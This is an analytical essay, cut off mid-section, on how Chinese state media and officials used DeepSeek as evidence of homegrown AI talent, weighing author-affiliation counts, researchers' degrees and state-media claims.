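# How the Chinese government and state media presented DeepSeek as proof of domestic talent

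## DeepSeek's team and where it was trained

In early 2025, Chinese officials and state media presented the AI company DeepSeek as evidence that China can train its own leading researchers. Some commentators wrote that the country no longer needs people who studied abroad. Both claims rest on the education of a few hundred people, most of whom appear to have earned their degrees at Chinese universities.

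DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. The fund already owned thousands of AI chips and employed people who knew how to use them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* lists this head start among the reasons for DeepSeek's success. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, and anyone could download it. Technology shares fell around the world within days.

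Statements about DeepSeek came from sources with very different levels of authority. The most authoritative is a readout, the official summary of a leader's meeting or speech, normally issued through the Xinhua news agency. The February 2025 symposium at which Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs has one. A minister's public statement ranks second and commits the ministry, but not the whole leadership. News reports in state media rank third. State media are outlets that the Chinese state or Communist Party owns or runs, such as Xinhua, People's Daily, CCTV, CGTN, China Daily and Global Times. Opinion columns in these outlets, such as the one about DeepSeek in the Global Times of 9 February 2025, rank lower because they show that an editor found the argument acceptable but do not announce policy. Private bloggers rank last, regardless of how many people read them.

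These voices made three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. DeepSeek's team trained in China.
2. Chinese universities can produce leading AI researchers.
3. China no longer needs people trained abroad.

Team members' biographies can show whether the claim about the team is true. If it is, it gives some support to the claim about Chinese universities, because a strong laboratory full of their graduates shows that they have produced such researchers at least once. It gives much less support to the claim of talent self-sufficiency, the idea that China can staff leading AI research without people trained abroad. China could train excellent researchers but too few of them. It could also still rely on returnees, Chinese researchers who studied or worked abroad and came back, to teach students and run other laboratories.

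### Liang's two interviews

The claim about the team originated with Liang. Before R1, he had given only two press interviews, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, on Fidelity's site. Both were with Waves, a sister publication of the Chinese business news outlet 36Kr.

The earlier interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* by Yu Lili (2023), dates from May 2023, when DeepSeek was still hiring its first staff. Yu told Liang that some investors thought suitable people worked only at places like OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, and asked whether he would recruit abroad. Liang replied that experienced people suit short-term goals, but that over a longer period basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more, and China had plenty of suitable candidates by that standard. The preference for local people thus came from a preference for young ones,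 and Liang added that new graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of the core technical posts.

Liang was more categorical in July 2024, two months after the release of V2, the model that first won DeepSeek attention in Silicon Valley. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a full English translation of the interview, he describes his staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral candidates in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. The interviewer remarked that other Chinese companies were obsessed with recruiting from overseas, and that the 50 best people in the field might not work for Chinese companies. Liang answered that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas and that "they are all local." He conceded that the "top 50 experts might not be in China," but said that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.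 A second translation, published alongside Yu's 2023 interview, has the same concession.

Liang made this claim about one team, half a year before R1, and acknowledged that the very best people might be elsewhere. His argument was about employers, and he did not credit Chinese universities. He told Waves that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He thought top talent in China was undervalued because so little ambitious research was done there that nobody had the chance to notice it.

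On 27 January 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reprinted the remark from 2023 in Chinese and English, and introduced it by saying that Liang believes in finding talent within China. Few outsiders knew at the time who worked at DeepSeek. CGTN's article put the team at fewer than ten people, based on the company's LinkedIn page. But Jiang had already noted in *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* that the technical report on V3, the model DeepSeek had published a month before CGTN's article, credits 150 researchers and engineers.

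### Counting the authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025) published the first systematic count in April 2025 in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a joint project of the Hoover Institution and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They listed all 223 people credited on the five main papers DeepSeek had published since January 2024. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free online catalogue of research publications, and wrote software to list the institutions on each person's publications in chronological order. They used this record in place of a career history, so someone whose papers all list Peking University counts as having stayed in China, and someone with one paper from Stanford counts as having a US tie.

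The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026, which added the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| People on every paper | 31 | 31 |
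| Of these, only Chinese affiliations | 14 (of 28 with data) | 10 |

The headline finding that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China comes from the fourth row, which leaves out everyone whose affiliations are not in OpenAlex. Among all 356 authors, the share confirmed never to have left is 41 percent in 2026.

The people who worked on every paper look less domestic than the rest. In 2025, half of those with available data had spent time at a foreign institution, and eight of them had a US tie. By 2026, only ten of the 31 had purely Chinese records, though the other 21 had not necessarily all been abroad, since some may have no usable record, as three did in 2025. Authors with US ties were also the most cited. In the update, the 80 of them average 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China.

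Zegart and Johnston took this as a warning to the United States that its universities train people who then leave, and that China now produces strong researchers who never go there. Their numbers support the claim about Chinese universities but offer little support for the view that foreign training has stopped mattering. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) reports the same results from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

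### How far to trust the record

OpenAlex records the affiliations listed on publications, not where people studied. A student who takes a master's in London but publishes nothing there will have no London affiliation, while a doctoral student from Beijing who spends four months in California may be permanently recorded as having a US tie. Of the 49 authors with US ties in 2025, 31 had them for a single year, which can mean a single paper. The data can therefore show only that a person published exclusively from Chinese institutions, not that he or she "never left China", as the Stanford brief puts it.

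Some of the 197 people credited on the V3 report are not researchers. DeepSeek listed 30 under data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from) and 17 under business and compliance. The schooling of these 47 people, nearly a quarter of the total, has little bearing on whether Chinese universities produce leading AI scientists.

The most serious problem is that many Chinese names look the same in Latin letters, so a catalogue that assigns papers by name can merge several people into one. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a complaint on OpenAlex's user forum, describes a metal alloy paper whose author's record also included a biomedical researcher's work. Another user replied that anyone whose work depends mainly on author records was right not to trust them.

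The DeepSeek study shows signs of the same fault. Its list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a fuel-cell manufacturer, and the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, although all four co-wrote papers from a company in Hangzhou. The study also lists Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States.

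The Wenfeng Liang whose travels appear in the database is almost certainly someone else, or several people, because nothing in the biography of DeepSeek's founder matches them. According to Tech Buzz China (2026), Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University, finishing in 2010. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that he never studied overseas. According to Yu's 2023 profile, he moved from university to a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and then went into finance. The profile also describes High-Flyer as the only top Chinese quantitative fund whose founders had not worked for American or European hedge funds.

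Other members of the team can be checked in the same way. Ryan Allen, a scholar of comparative education, searched for the CVs and personal pages of DeepSeek's core contributors and published the results name by name in College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*. Set beside the affiliation records, they look like this:

| Researcher | Record in Zegart and Johnston | Education according to College Towns |
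|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years across UCLA and Optica, an optics society | University of Science and Technology of China; PhD, Tsinghua |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Career began in the US | Bachelor's and master's, Peking University |
| Peiyi Wang | Went to the US and stayed; Boston College | Tianjin University; PhD, Peking University |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Microsoft Research in the UK | Bachelor's and PhD, Sun Yat-sen University |
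| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University; PhD, Tsinghua |
| Junxiao Song | South Korea | Zhejiang University; PhD, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |

Some of these pairs are compatible; for example, Shao could have visited Michigan during a Tsinghua doctorate. But eight years in American optics do not fit Xie's education, and Wang can hardly have settled in Boston while doing core work on R1. Removing only Xie and Liang would cut the 2025 study's count of central staff with foreign ties from 14 to 12.

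Errors of this kind probably make the studies understate how domestic the team is, though nobody can say by how much without checking a few hundred CVs. When a catalogue merges two people, it combines their institutions and publications, so a researcher who never left China can appear to be a much-cited one with a foreign career. This may partly explain the finding that authors with US ties are the most cited. It would also help explain why the average DeepSeek author in 2025 had 61 published works, a surprisingly high number for a staff that Liang described as mostly recent graduates.

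### What the degrees show

Allen's journal version, Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, has a smaller sample but is more reliable on this point. He looked for the educational backgrounds of 31 people, the core contributors to several papers plus those whom DeepSeek had marked as departed, and found them for 22. Zizheng Pan earned a doctorate at Monash University in Australia, Xingchao Liu at the University of Texas at Austin, and Song in Hong Kong. The known degrees of the other 19 all come from mainland China, though one of the 19 had been a visiting student at Stanford.

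The great majority of the core team are therefore "domestically trained" in the sense of holding mainland degrees. Slightly fewer are if the term means never having studied elsewhere, and it is false to apply it to everyone. Even Liang's remark about V2 needs qualifying, because Song, who has a Hong Kong doctorate, worked on that model, though whether such a degree makes someone a returnee from "overseas" depends on how the word is used. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney was more cautious in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, calling the founders and core technical staff "almost entirely" products of Chinese higher education.

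Of the 13 supervisors and mentors Allen could identify for these graduates, eight held only Chinese degrees, although he had expected the professors to have studied in the West. The professors' degrees are better evidence for the claim about universities than the students' own, because they suggest that the teaching has also become largely domestic. The other five professors had doctorates from Tokyo, Singapore, Cornell, Stanford and the University of California, Irvine, so returnees and emigrants still had a part in the teaching.

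Some of the team's foreign ties do not appear in degrees or passports. Four of the 13 mentors worked, or had worked, for Microsoft's research arm, mainly at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. Sun Yat-sen University and the laboratory's Ming Zhou jointly supervised the doctorate of Guo, a lead researcher on R1, according to Tech Buzz China's profile of him (2026). Zhou also supervised the Beihang University doctorate of Yu Wu, another core contributor to R1, according to Asia Times. Xie was an intern at the laboratory. Allen rightly observes that such an intern need never visit the United States, and by any ordinary definition these people trained in China. But they trained partly inside an American company, which makes them awkward examples of a purely national training system. Guo's affiliation record lists Microsoft Research in Britain, which is probably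 a mistaken reference to the Beijing laboratory.

### The team since 2025

DeepSeek's early hiring rules favoured people who had had little time to work elsewhere. A headhunter quoted in KrASIA's *Fresh faces bold results DeepSeek’s rise in AI* said the usual maximum was three to five years of experience and that the company often rejected candidates with more than eight. Three doctoral interns were core authors of its paper on mathematical reasoning.

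Some of those people have since drawn interest from other companies, and Guo reportedly moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2026. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an English version of an unofficial transcript that Liang has not confirmed, quotes him telling investors in 2026 that the shortage of AI talent is "just a phase" that training will end in two or three years.

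The newer staff look somewhat more international than the old. Between the two Hoover counts, the number of authors with known affiliations rose by 70. The number with only Chinese affiliations rose by 34 and the number with a US tie by 31, so people with American experience make up a much larger share of the increase than of the original team. The comparison is rough because the update applied a stricter rule for including authors, and the same confusion of names may have inflated the later figure. But if even half of those 31 additions are real, DeepSeek was still hiring people with American experience after it had become the standard example of a company that didn't need them.

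## What state media said about the team

The idea that China could do without people trained abroad has one clear source in the state press, an opinion column published late on 9 February 2025. *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025; title as published) ran in English under the label "Observer" in Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In a few hundred words, the columnist argued from the team's schooling in China that the country could be self-sufficient in talent.

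### The column of 9 February

The columnist writes that DeepSeek has fewer than 140 people, that the average age in research and development is about 28, and that nearly all the engineers and researchers studied at Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, Peking University and Sun Yat-sen. Most of this is accurate. The headcount is slightly lower than the number of people credited in the V3 report, but the claim that nearly all of them studied at Chinese universities fits the degrees that Allen later traced.

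Immediately after listing the universities, the columnist concludes that cutting-edge innovation "no longer relies on expatriate expertise or foreign-educated professionals." This extends the argument from DeepSeek's employees to a whole field, without specifying a company or country. The claim makes sense only as a statement about China, because it is false of the United States. The columnist later writes that American dominance has long depended on researchers from abroad, particularly from China.

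The column does not contain the evidence needed to support the claim about China as a whole. The columnist gives no figures for who works at Alibaba, ByteDance and the other laboratories, or for who teaches the students. DeepSeek is also an unusual company to generalise from, because Liang prefers to hire new graduates.

The columnist then turns to Silicon Valley, which grew strong by attracting talented people from all over the world. Many had assumed that nobody could copy this model, least of all a country with a reputation for rote learning, and the columnist says DeepSeek "turns that assumption on its head." But DeepSeek hired locally, which is nearly the opposite of Silicon Valley's model. Its success is evidence against the narrower belief that Chinese schools produce people who can only memorise.

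The columnist credits education policy, writing that DeepSeek's success "proves" that Chinese universities now produce first-class scientists and suggests that reforms in science and engineering teaching are starting to work. The first claim is reasonable, at least for the best universities. The second is about causes, and a team of 140 is too little evidence to settle it. A country with millions of graduates a year will have some brilliant ones whether or not the teaching has improved, and DeepSeek recruited from the very top. The columnist also lists international collaboration among the things China has fostered over the past two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that foreign expertise has become unnecessary.

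Near the end, the article concedes that it would be "premature" to say that China had overtaken Silicon Valley, which still leads in capital, infrastructure and willingness to take risks. It does not list talent among Silicon Valley's advantages. Two weeks later Xinmin Weekly, a state-owned magazine that praised DeepSeek's local staff just as warmly, reported that the United States had a clear lead in talent. It cited a survey of leading AI researchers in which the United States had 60 percent of the top AI institutions and was the workplace of choice for 57 percent of the top 2 percent of researchers. The same survey found that China educated almost half of the world's leading AI researchers. These figures support the claim about Chinese universities, but they also show that China was still far from keeping the people it educated.

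### What other Chinese writers credited

The closest thing to an official verdict on the team came from DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang, twelve days before the column. The publicity department of the Communist Party's Zhejiang committee posted a commentary on WeChat on 28 January, which Pekingnology translated in *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025). A provincial party department has more authority than a newspaper columnist, but it cannot commit the leadership in Beijing to a position.

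The Zhejiang officials credited the team's youth, reporting that more than half of its members were born after 1995 and more than three quarters after 1990. They concluded that institutions should trust young people with responsibility and let them move more freely between universities, research institutes and companies. The rest of their account points away from talent self-sufficiency. They did not mention where anyone had studied, and they named "shortages of top-tier talent" among the difficulties facing Chinese technology companies. They also wanted China to integrate talent and capital from around the world, and warned readers against boasting that the country was "light-years ahead."

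Early coverage in the national press focused on money and chips. B.R. Deepak, a professor of Chinese studies in New Delhi, surveyed it in The Sunday Guardian's *What Chinese media and experts are saying on AI disruptor DeepSeek*. Xinhua stressed that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at an eighteenth of the training cost and with a team a tenth of the size, so it presented the staff mainly as a sign of the company's economy. Science and Technology Daily argued that Chinese companies were no longer imitators. On 28 January, the Global Times ran a report in which an industry observer called DeepSeek proof that American export controls had failed and hoped that the two countries would cooperate. Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?* summarises that report and does not mention the team's schooling.

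On 6 February, China Daily's *Ingenuity of talents will help China overcome hurdles put in its path* (2025) quoted China's ambassador to the United Nations: "Never, ever underestimate the ingenuity of Chinese scientists and engineers." It credited the intelligence of the Chinese people and strong policy support, but did not mention the country's universities.

People's Daily and its offshoots covered DeepSeek several times, and their contributors explained its success differently. In February, Yao Xu of Fudan University told the paper's Overseas Edition that "localized talent teams" and open-source releases had made the breakthrough possible, according to the English summary in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yao 2025). The political scientist Zheng Yongnian, interviewed by Xiakedao, a social media account of the same edition, credited openness. He called DeepSeek a victory for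 open source and said China's progress is built on it, according to Huanqiu's *对话郑永年* ("A conversation with Zheng Yongnian"). Since open source means building on what people elsewhere have published, Zheng's explanation makes it hard to present DeepSeek as a purely national achievement.

*中国年轻一代* ("China's young generation"), a People's Daily feature from April (Li, 2025), presented DeepSeek and the animated film *Ne Zha 2* as triumphs of young people. Li called DeepSeek's staff a "purely domestic" (纯国产) local team, a phrase more often used for manufactured goods, and repeated the figure that three quarters of them were born after 1990. "Purely" is an overstatement, because a few core contributors have foreign doctorates. The feature ends with experts urging young people to be confident without feeling superior and to learn from other civilisations.

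The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who runs an elite undergraduate class at Tsinghua, gave the most careful version of this argument. In a People's Daily feature of 30 May, available as Huanqiu's *让更多科研人才展示才华、大显身手* (2025) ("Let more researchers show their talent"), he wrote that "some" of DeepSeek's developers had completed their higher education in China. He added that some of the domestically trained candidates he saw when hiring teachers were world-class, and that China's system of independent talent training (自主培养) was maturing. That phrase was already official vocabulary, and above Yao's text the editors printed a June 2024 letter in which Xi Jinping had asked him to keep exploring such training. Yao also wrote that China still had work to do on original research. His own career is an example of what foreign experience has contributed, since he earned his doctorates in the United States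 and taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004.

Education specialists had the strongest professional reason to claim DeepSeek's success. *DeepSeek’s Chinese-Style Innovation Restores China’s Educational Confidence* (Wang, 2025), from the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, a state research institute in Beijing, credits secondary schools as well as universities. Wang argues that competition in Chinese schools is a heavy burden but brings out motivation and resilience, and says that 85 percent of DeepSeek's team came through experimental science classes at selective schools. Wang gives no source for that figure, and without it the argument for the schools is mostly assertion. Calculating it would require the school records of more than a hundred people, and even their university degrees have been hard to trace.

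Chinese commentators also disagreed about how innovative DeepSeek was. Andrew Yao considered it original, "from 0 to 1" innovation. Wang thought it had no revolutionary technology but combined existing methods ingeniously. The economist Xu Chenggang, whom Deepak quotes, denied that it was a breakthrough because it had not discovered new scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power. Researchers at a policy centre in Guangdong replied that heavy investment no longer guaranteed high performance. If Wang or Xu is right, DeepSeek is good evidence that China trains excellent engineers, but weaker evidence of the originality that critics of rote learning say China lacks.

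By the autumn, at least one national paper had become more critical. DeepSeek's paper on R1 appeared on the cover of *Nature* in September 2025, and Economic Daily's *让更多青年科技人才脱颖而出* (2025) ("Let more young scientific talent stand out") used the occasion to list problems with how China trains and uses young scientists. It cited thin support early in their careers, poor evaluation methods, and a survey in which nearly 60 percent of young researchers said that filling in forms took up a lot of their time.

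| Date in 2025 | Text | What gets the credit | Strongest claim about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Zhejiang party publicity department, in Pekingnology | Young researchers, open source | None |
| 6 February | China Daily | Chinese ingenuity, policy support | None |
| 9 February | Global Times | Universities and education reform | Innovation no longer relies on foreign-educated people |
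| 15 February | Yao Xu, in Yao | Local teams, open source | The team is local |
| 24 February | Xinmin Weekly | Hiring of untested young people | Nearly all staff trained in China |
| February (submitted) | Wang | Schools and universities | Chinese education produces top innovators |
| 13 April | People's Daily, in Li | A confident young generation | The team is "purely domestic" |
| 30 May | Andrew Yao, in Huanqiu | A maturing training system | Some domestically trained people are world-class |
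| 12 October | Economic Daily | Young scientists | None |

Of the writers of these nine texts, only the Global Times columnist claims that foreign-educated people are no longer needed, in one sentence of an opinion piece. The nine texts are a tiny part of what the Chinese press published on DeepSeek, and none comes from Guangming Daily or China Education Daily, the national papers most concerned with education, so other columnists may well have written the same thing. The contrast with the Zhejiang commentary still matters, because the party officials closest to the company were asking for more talent from abroad.

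### An American article in Chinese translation

Private bloggers were less restrained in praising China's schools. One post was headlined "DeepSeek's success proves that our education is awesome," according to a New York Times article of 10 February 2025, which DT Next reprinted as *What DeepSeek's success says about China's ability to nurture talent*. Other commenters pointed to the number of science doctorates that China awards each year. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, had similarly attributed China's progress in AI to fierce competition in its schools.

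The Times reporter accepted much of this but argued that the weak points lay elsewhere. Yiran Chen, a professor of engineering at Duke University, saw no big gap between Chinese and American AI education, "but the constraint is really from other parts." The reporter identified those parts as a punishing corporate culture and a Communist Party that puts control before growth. After the government's crackdown on technology companies began in 2020, layoffs and uncertainty made the industry less attractive to top students, and record numbers applied for civil service jobs. Yanbo Wang of the University of Hong Kong thought political approval had partly shielded AI from this loss of talent, but he added that nobody could know what Chinese AI would have looked like under a more tolerant government.

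Liang's general views were in line with the critics'. He had told an interviewer that innovation "requires as little intervention and management as possible," and that it often comes by itself and cannot be planned, "let alone taught." That is hard to reconcile with a column that credits two decades of education policy. But according to the Times, Liang moved from speculative trading into AI partly because of a separate government crackdown on trading, so state intervention did help bring about DeepSeek.

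Two days later the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times carried a shortened translation under a new headline, "US media: DeepSeek's success highlights China's educational advantages." Set beside the original, the Global Times translation differs in ways that matter to the argument:

- Chen's compliment to Chinese education is there, but his next sentence, about the constraint lying elsewhere, is gone.
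- The translation keeps the finding of MacroPolo, a Chicago research group, that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers had studied at Chinese undergraduate institutions. It omits the next sentence, that most top researchers still worked in the United States.
- The Times wrote that China's "best and brightest" had gone abroad for decades and that many had stayed there. In the translation, "some" excellent students once did so.
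- The passages on corporate culture, party control and the technology crackdown are missing, as are Liang's remarks about intervention.

The editors of the digest kept Yanbo Wang's warning that China's competitiveness depends partly on how it treats private investors and entrepreneurs. But they cut the second half of Chen's remark, one short sentence, which reversed the emphasis of his answer. They also left out where researchers work. That omission is more serious for the question of self-sufficiency because it removes the evidence that China was educating many top researchers it did not employ.

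The Times article opened by reporting that "to many Chinese" DeepSeek was a victory for their education system, and then qualified that view. The new headline presented the view to Chinese readers as an American judgment. Xuenan Wang's commentary on educational confidence, submitted later that month, cited the article as a sign of attention "at home and abroad" but left out its reservations. The Times had relied on Liang for the statement that the whole core team attended university in China.

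The counts Zegart and Johnston published that April would have been better outside confirmation, because they did not depend on Liang's word. Neither Andrew Yao's article in May nor the Economic Daily comment in October mentions them. Yao's "some" is more modest than the summary in the Stanford HAI brief, which states that nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers had been educated or trained in China. A Chinese editor who quoted that line would have had to decide whether to mention that a quarter of the DeepSeek authors had American ties.

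### The message abroad

Accounts linked to the Chinese state promoted DeepSeek to foreign audiences within days of R1's release. Graphika, a New York company that analyses online influence campaigns, found that the accounts included those of diplomats, embassies and state media, and that they posted on X, Facebook and Instagram as well as the Chinese platforms Weibo and Toutiao. *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, a Reuters story in Business Recorder, reports that Graphika saw a small rise in discussion on X just after 20 January and a much larger one from Friday the 24th. The discussion built up over the weekend before American technology shares fell on Monday. Graphika also found a video on a YouTube channel that behaved like part of Shadow Play, a covert pro-China network. These findings do not show that the accounts caused the excitement or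 the fall in shares, since DeepSeek's app was climbing the download charts at the same time.

The accounts promoted the idea that a cheap and capable Chinese model threatened American dominance. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund that tracks Russian and Chinese state messaging, found much the same in its weekly review. State media described DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment for AI," repeated praise from Donald Trump, and mocked the United States and Europe for falling behind. Chinese officials used similar language. Huang Kunming, party secretary of Guangdong province, said DeepSeek was "shaking up the American AI giants," in a speech quoted by MEMRI's *Chinese Media Praises Chinese AI Company DeepSeek* (2025).

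Neither Graphika nor the Alliance reported any messages about where DeepSeek's staff had studied. That fits the early Chinese coverage, which was mostly about cost and export controls, but it does not prove that the subject was absent, since CGTN had carried Liang's remark about local talent in English. Both monitors look for geopolitical rivalry and would tend to classify DeepSeek posts that way, and their findings cover the days before the Global Times column appeared.

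The Alliance also noticed that state-affiliated accounts ignored OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly used its data, which challenges the "homegrown" label in another way. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

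If some of the ability of DeepSeek's models came from American ones, the models are weaker evidence of what their makers learned at university. How much weaker depends on how much distillation can improve a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that the improvement is limited. He said the distillation campaigns that American companies attribute to DeepSeek and others are serious, but "do not fully explain" China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

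## How China's leaders used DeepSeek in early 2025

Liang Wenfeng met China's premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Li was holding a symposium to hear comments on his draft annual government work report from academics, entrepreneurs and people from education, culture, health and sport, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). The profile on Fidelity's site noted how young Liang looked in the television footage, among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates.

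Officials must have drawn up the guest list before R1 had made any impression, when DeepSeek's reputation rested on V3 and its earlier models, so the invitation cannot have been a reward for R1's success. It was also not unusual for the premier to consult someone from the AI industry. Science and Technology Daily (2024) reported that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, spoke at the equivalent symposium in January 2024. Li took his master's degree in the United States, so an all-Chinese education was evidently not required for an invitation. The 2025 invitation does show that the government took DeepSeek seriously before most foreign investors had heard of it.

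### The symposium of 17 February

Four weeks later Liang attended a more prominent meeting in Beijing, where Xi Jinping addressed private entrepreneurs. Li Qiang and the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025), published while the news was still coming in, reported that Xi presided. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), reported that the meeting was presided over by Wang Huning, the head of the national political advisory body.

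Xi had last held a symposium specifically for private companies on 1 November 2018. He also met business leaders in July 2020, but that group included executives from state-owned and foreign companies, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. In 2018 entrepreneurs feared that the state was squeezing them out, and Xi promised tax cuts and easier credit. In 2020 businesses were worried about the pandemic.

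By 2025 many private companies had been through the crackdown on technology firms. The leadership was using the guest list to show which industries it now favoured. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, counted 31 invited entrepreneurs, many of them founders of companies in semiconductors, AI, new energy and robotics. RIETI attributes the presence of food producers and a cybersecurity company to the government's concern with national security. Property developers, whose industry was in a deep slump, were absent. Five of the guests were born after 1980, and five ran companies based in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city.

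Xinhua named six entrepreneurs who spoke:

- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and chips
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the agricultural company New Hope
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, best known for its phones

Liang was not among the speakers, as far as the official record shows. His presence became public when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, listed him as a participant together with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent, according to Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Geopolitechs, working from the footage, placed all three in the front row. The five technology companies whose heads did speak all make physical products. If the organisers had wanted to put AI models at the centre of the event,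 they could have asked Liang, the founder of the country's most famous AI laboratory, to speak.

### What Xi said to the entrepreneurs

The longer Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated in full, does not mention DeepSeek or AI. Xi told the entrepreneurs that the party's policy towards private business would not change, and that their difficulties were local and temporary. He promised fairer access to markets, easier financing, action on unpaid bills and an end to arbitrary fines and inspections. In return he asked them to be patriotic, obey the law, innovate and concentrate on their main business.

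Xi mentioned talent once in the speech, when he listed the conditions that would give private companies new opportunities: a vast talent pool, progress in education and technology, well-developed industry and infrastructure, and a market of more than 1.4 billion people. He did not say where the talent had trained or whether China had enough of it. In March the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published two extracts from the speech in a collection of Xi's remarks on state and private enterprise. Neither extract mentions AI or talent.

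In accounts of the meeting, all the comments about DeepSeek came from people other than Xi. Global Times quoted Hu Qimu, an official at a digital economy forum, who cited DeepSeek and Unitree as examples of private companies' ability to innovate. RIETI took Liang's attendance as proof that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy, and called DeepSeek important to the goal of technological self-reliance. That is a plausible reading of government policy in general, but Xi's reported remarks to the entrepreneurs were mostly about the business climate.

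DeepSeek was probably useful to the leadership that month for economic reasons. Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong had been rising since January, and in a note quoted by Bloomberg, Goldman Sachs credited R1 and other new Chinese models with helping to start the rally. The research firm China Policy argued in *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* that Xi hoped to use such good news to build wider confidence among private businesses. Officials took other steps for the same purpose on the same day. The Supreme People's Court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations, and the legislature's leaders scheduled another review of a draft law to promote the private economy. You Chuanman, a legal scholar in Singapore, told Bloomberg that Xi's personal presence was the strongest signal China could send.

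By inviting Liang, the leadership showed officials, banks and investors that it approved of DeepSeek, but it did not say why. DeepSeek's low costs, its open release of its models and its success despite American export controls were all good reasons to invite him, and none depends on where its staff had studied. The dairy company Feihe was also invited, and nobody took that as a statement about its employees' education. The symposium is therefore strong evidence that Xi backed DeepSeek, but it is no evidence that he endorsed the claims about its staff.

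### The legislature's spokesman

Officials spoke about DeepSeek at the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. On 4 March a reporter asked Lou Qinjian, the legislature's spokesman, about China's progress in AI. Lou called the achievement of DeepSeek's young team "commendable," according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek’s progress shows rise of China’s AI companies, says official* (2025). Fan's China Daily article *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (2025) reported that Lou also said DeepSeek represented a group of rising Chinese AI companies. He said young and middle-aged people made up most of these companies' teams and were becoming the backbone of the country's scientific progress.

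Lou praised the staff for their youth, as the Zhejiang party officials had done in January, but the reports do not mention him saying anything about their schooling. He spoke mainly about openness. The Fujian newspaper Haixia Dushibao, drawing on Xinhua, reported that he credited DeepSeek's open-source approach with spreading AI around the world and contributing "Chinese wisdom," and that he said technology could advance by more than one path. Global Times' *DeepSeek's progress shows China tech's inclusiveness* (2025) and Newsgd's *DeepSeek's progress demonstrates inclusiveness of Chinese technology* have the same theme in their headlines. The message was at least partly for foreign governments, since Lou then promoted China's proposals for the global governance of AI. According to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site, reporters asked him afterwards whether he used DeepSeek, and he said that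 he did and that he had studied computer science.

### The education minister's answer

The next day Huai Jinpeng, the education minister, made the clearest official link between DeepSeek and Chinese education. He spoke in the "ministers' corridor," a series of short interviews outside the legislature's chamber after its opening meeting. A Xinhua reporter asked him about DeepSeek and humanoid robots, which had danced in the televised Spring Festival gala a few weeks earlier.

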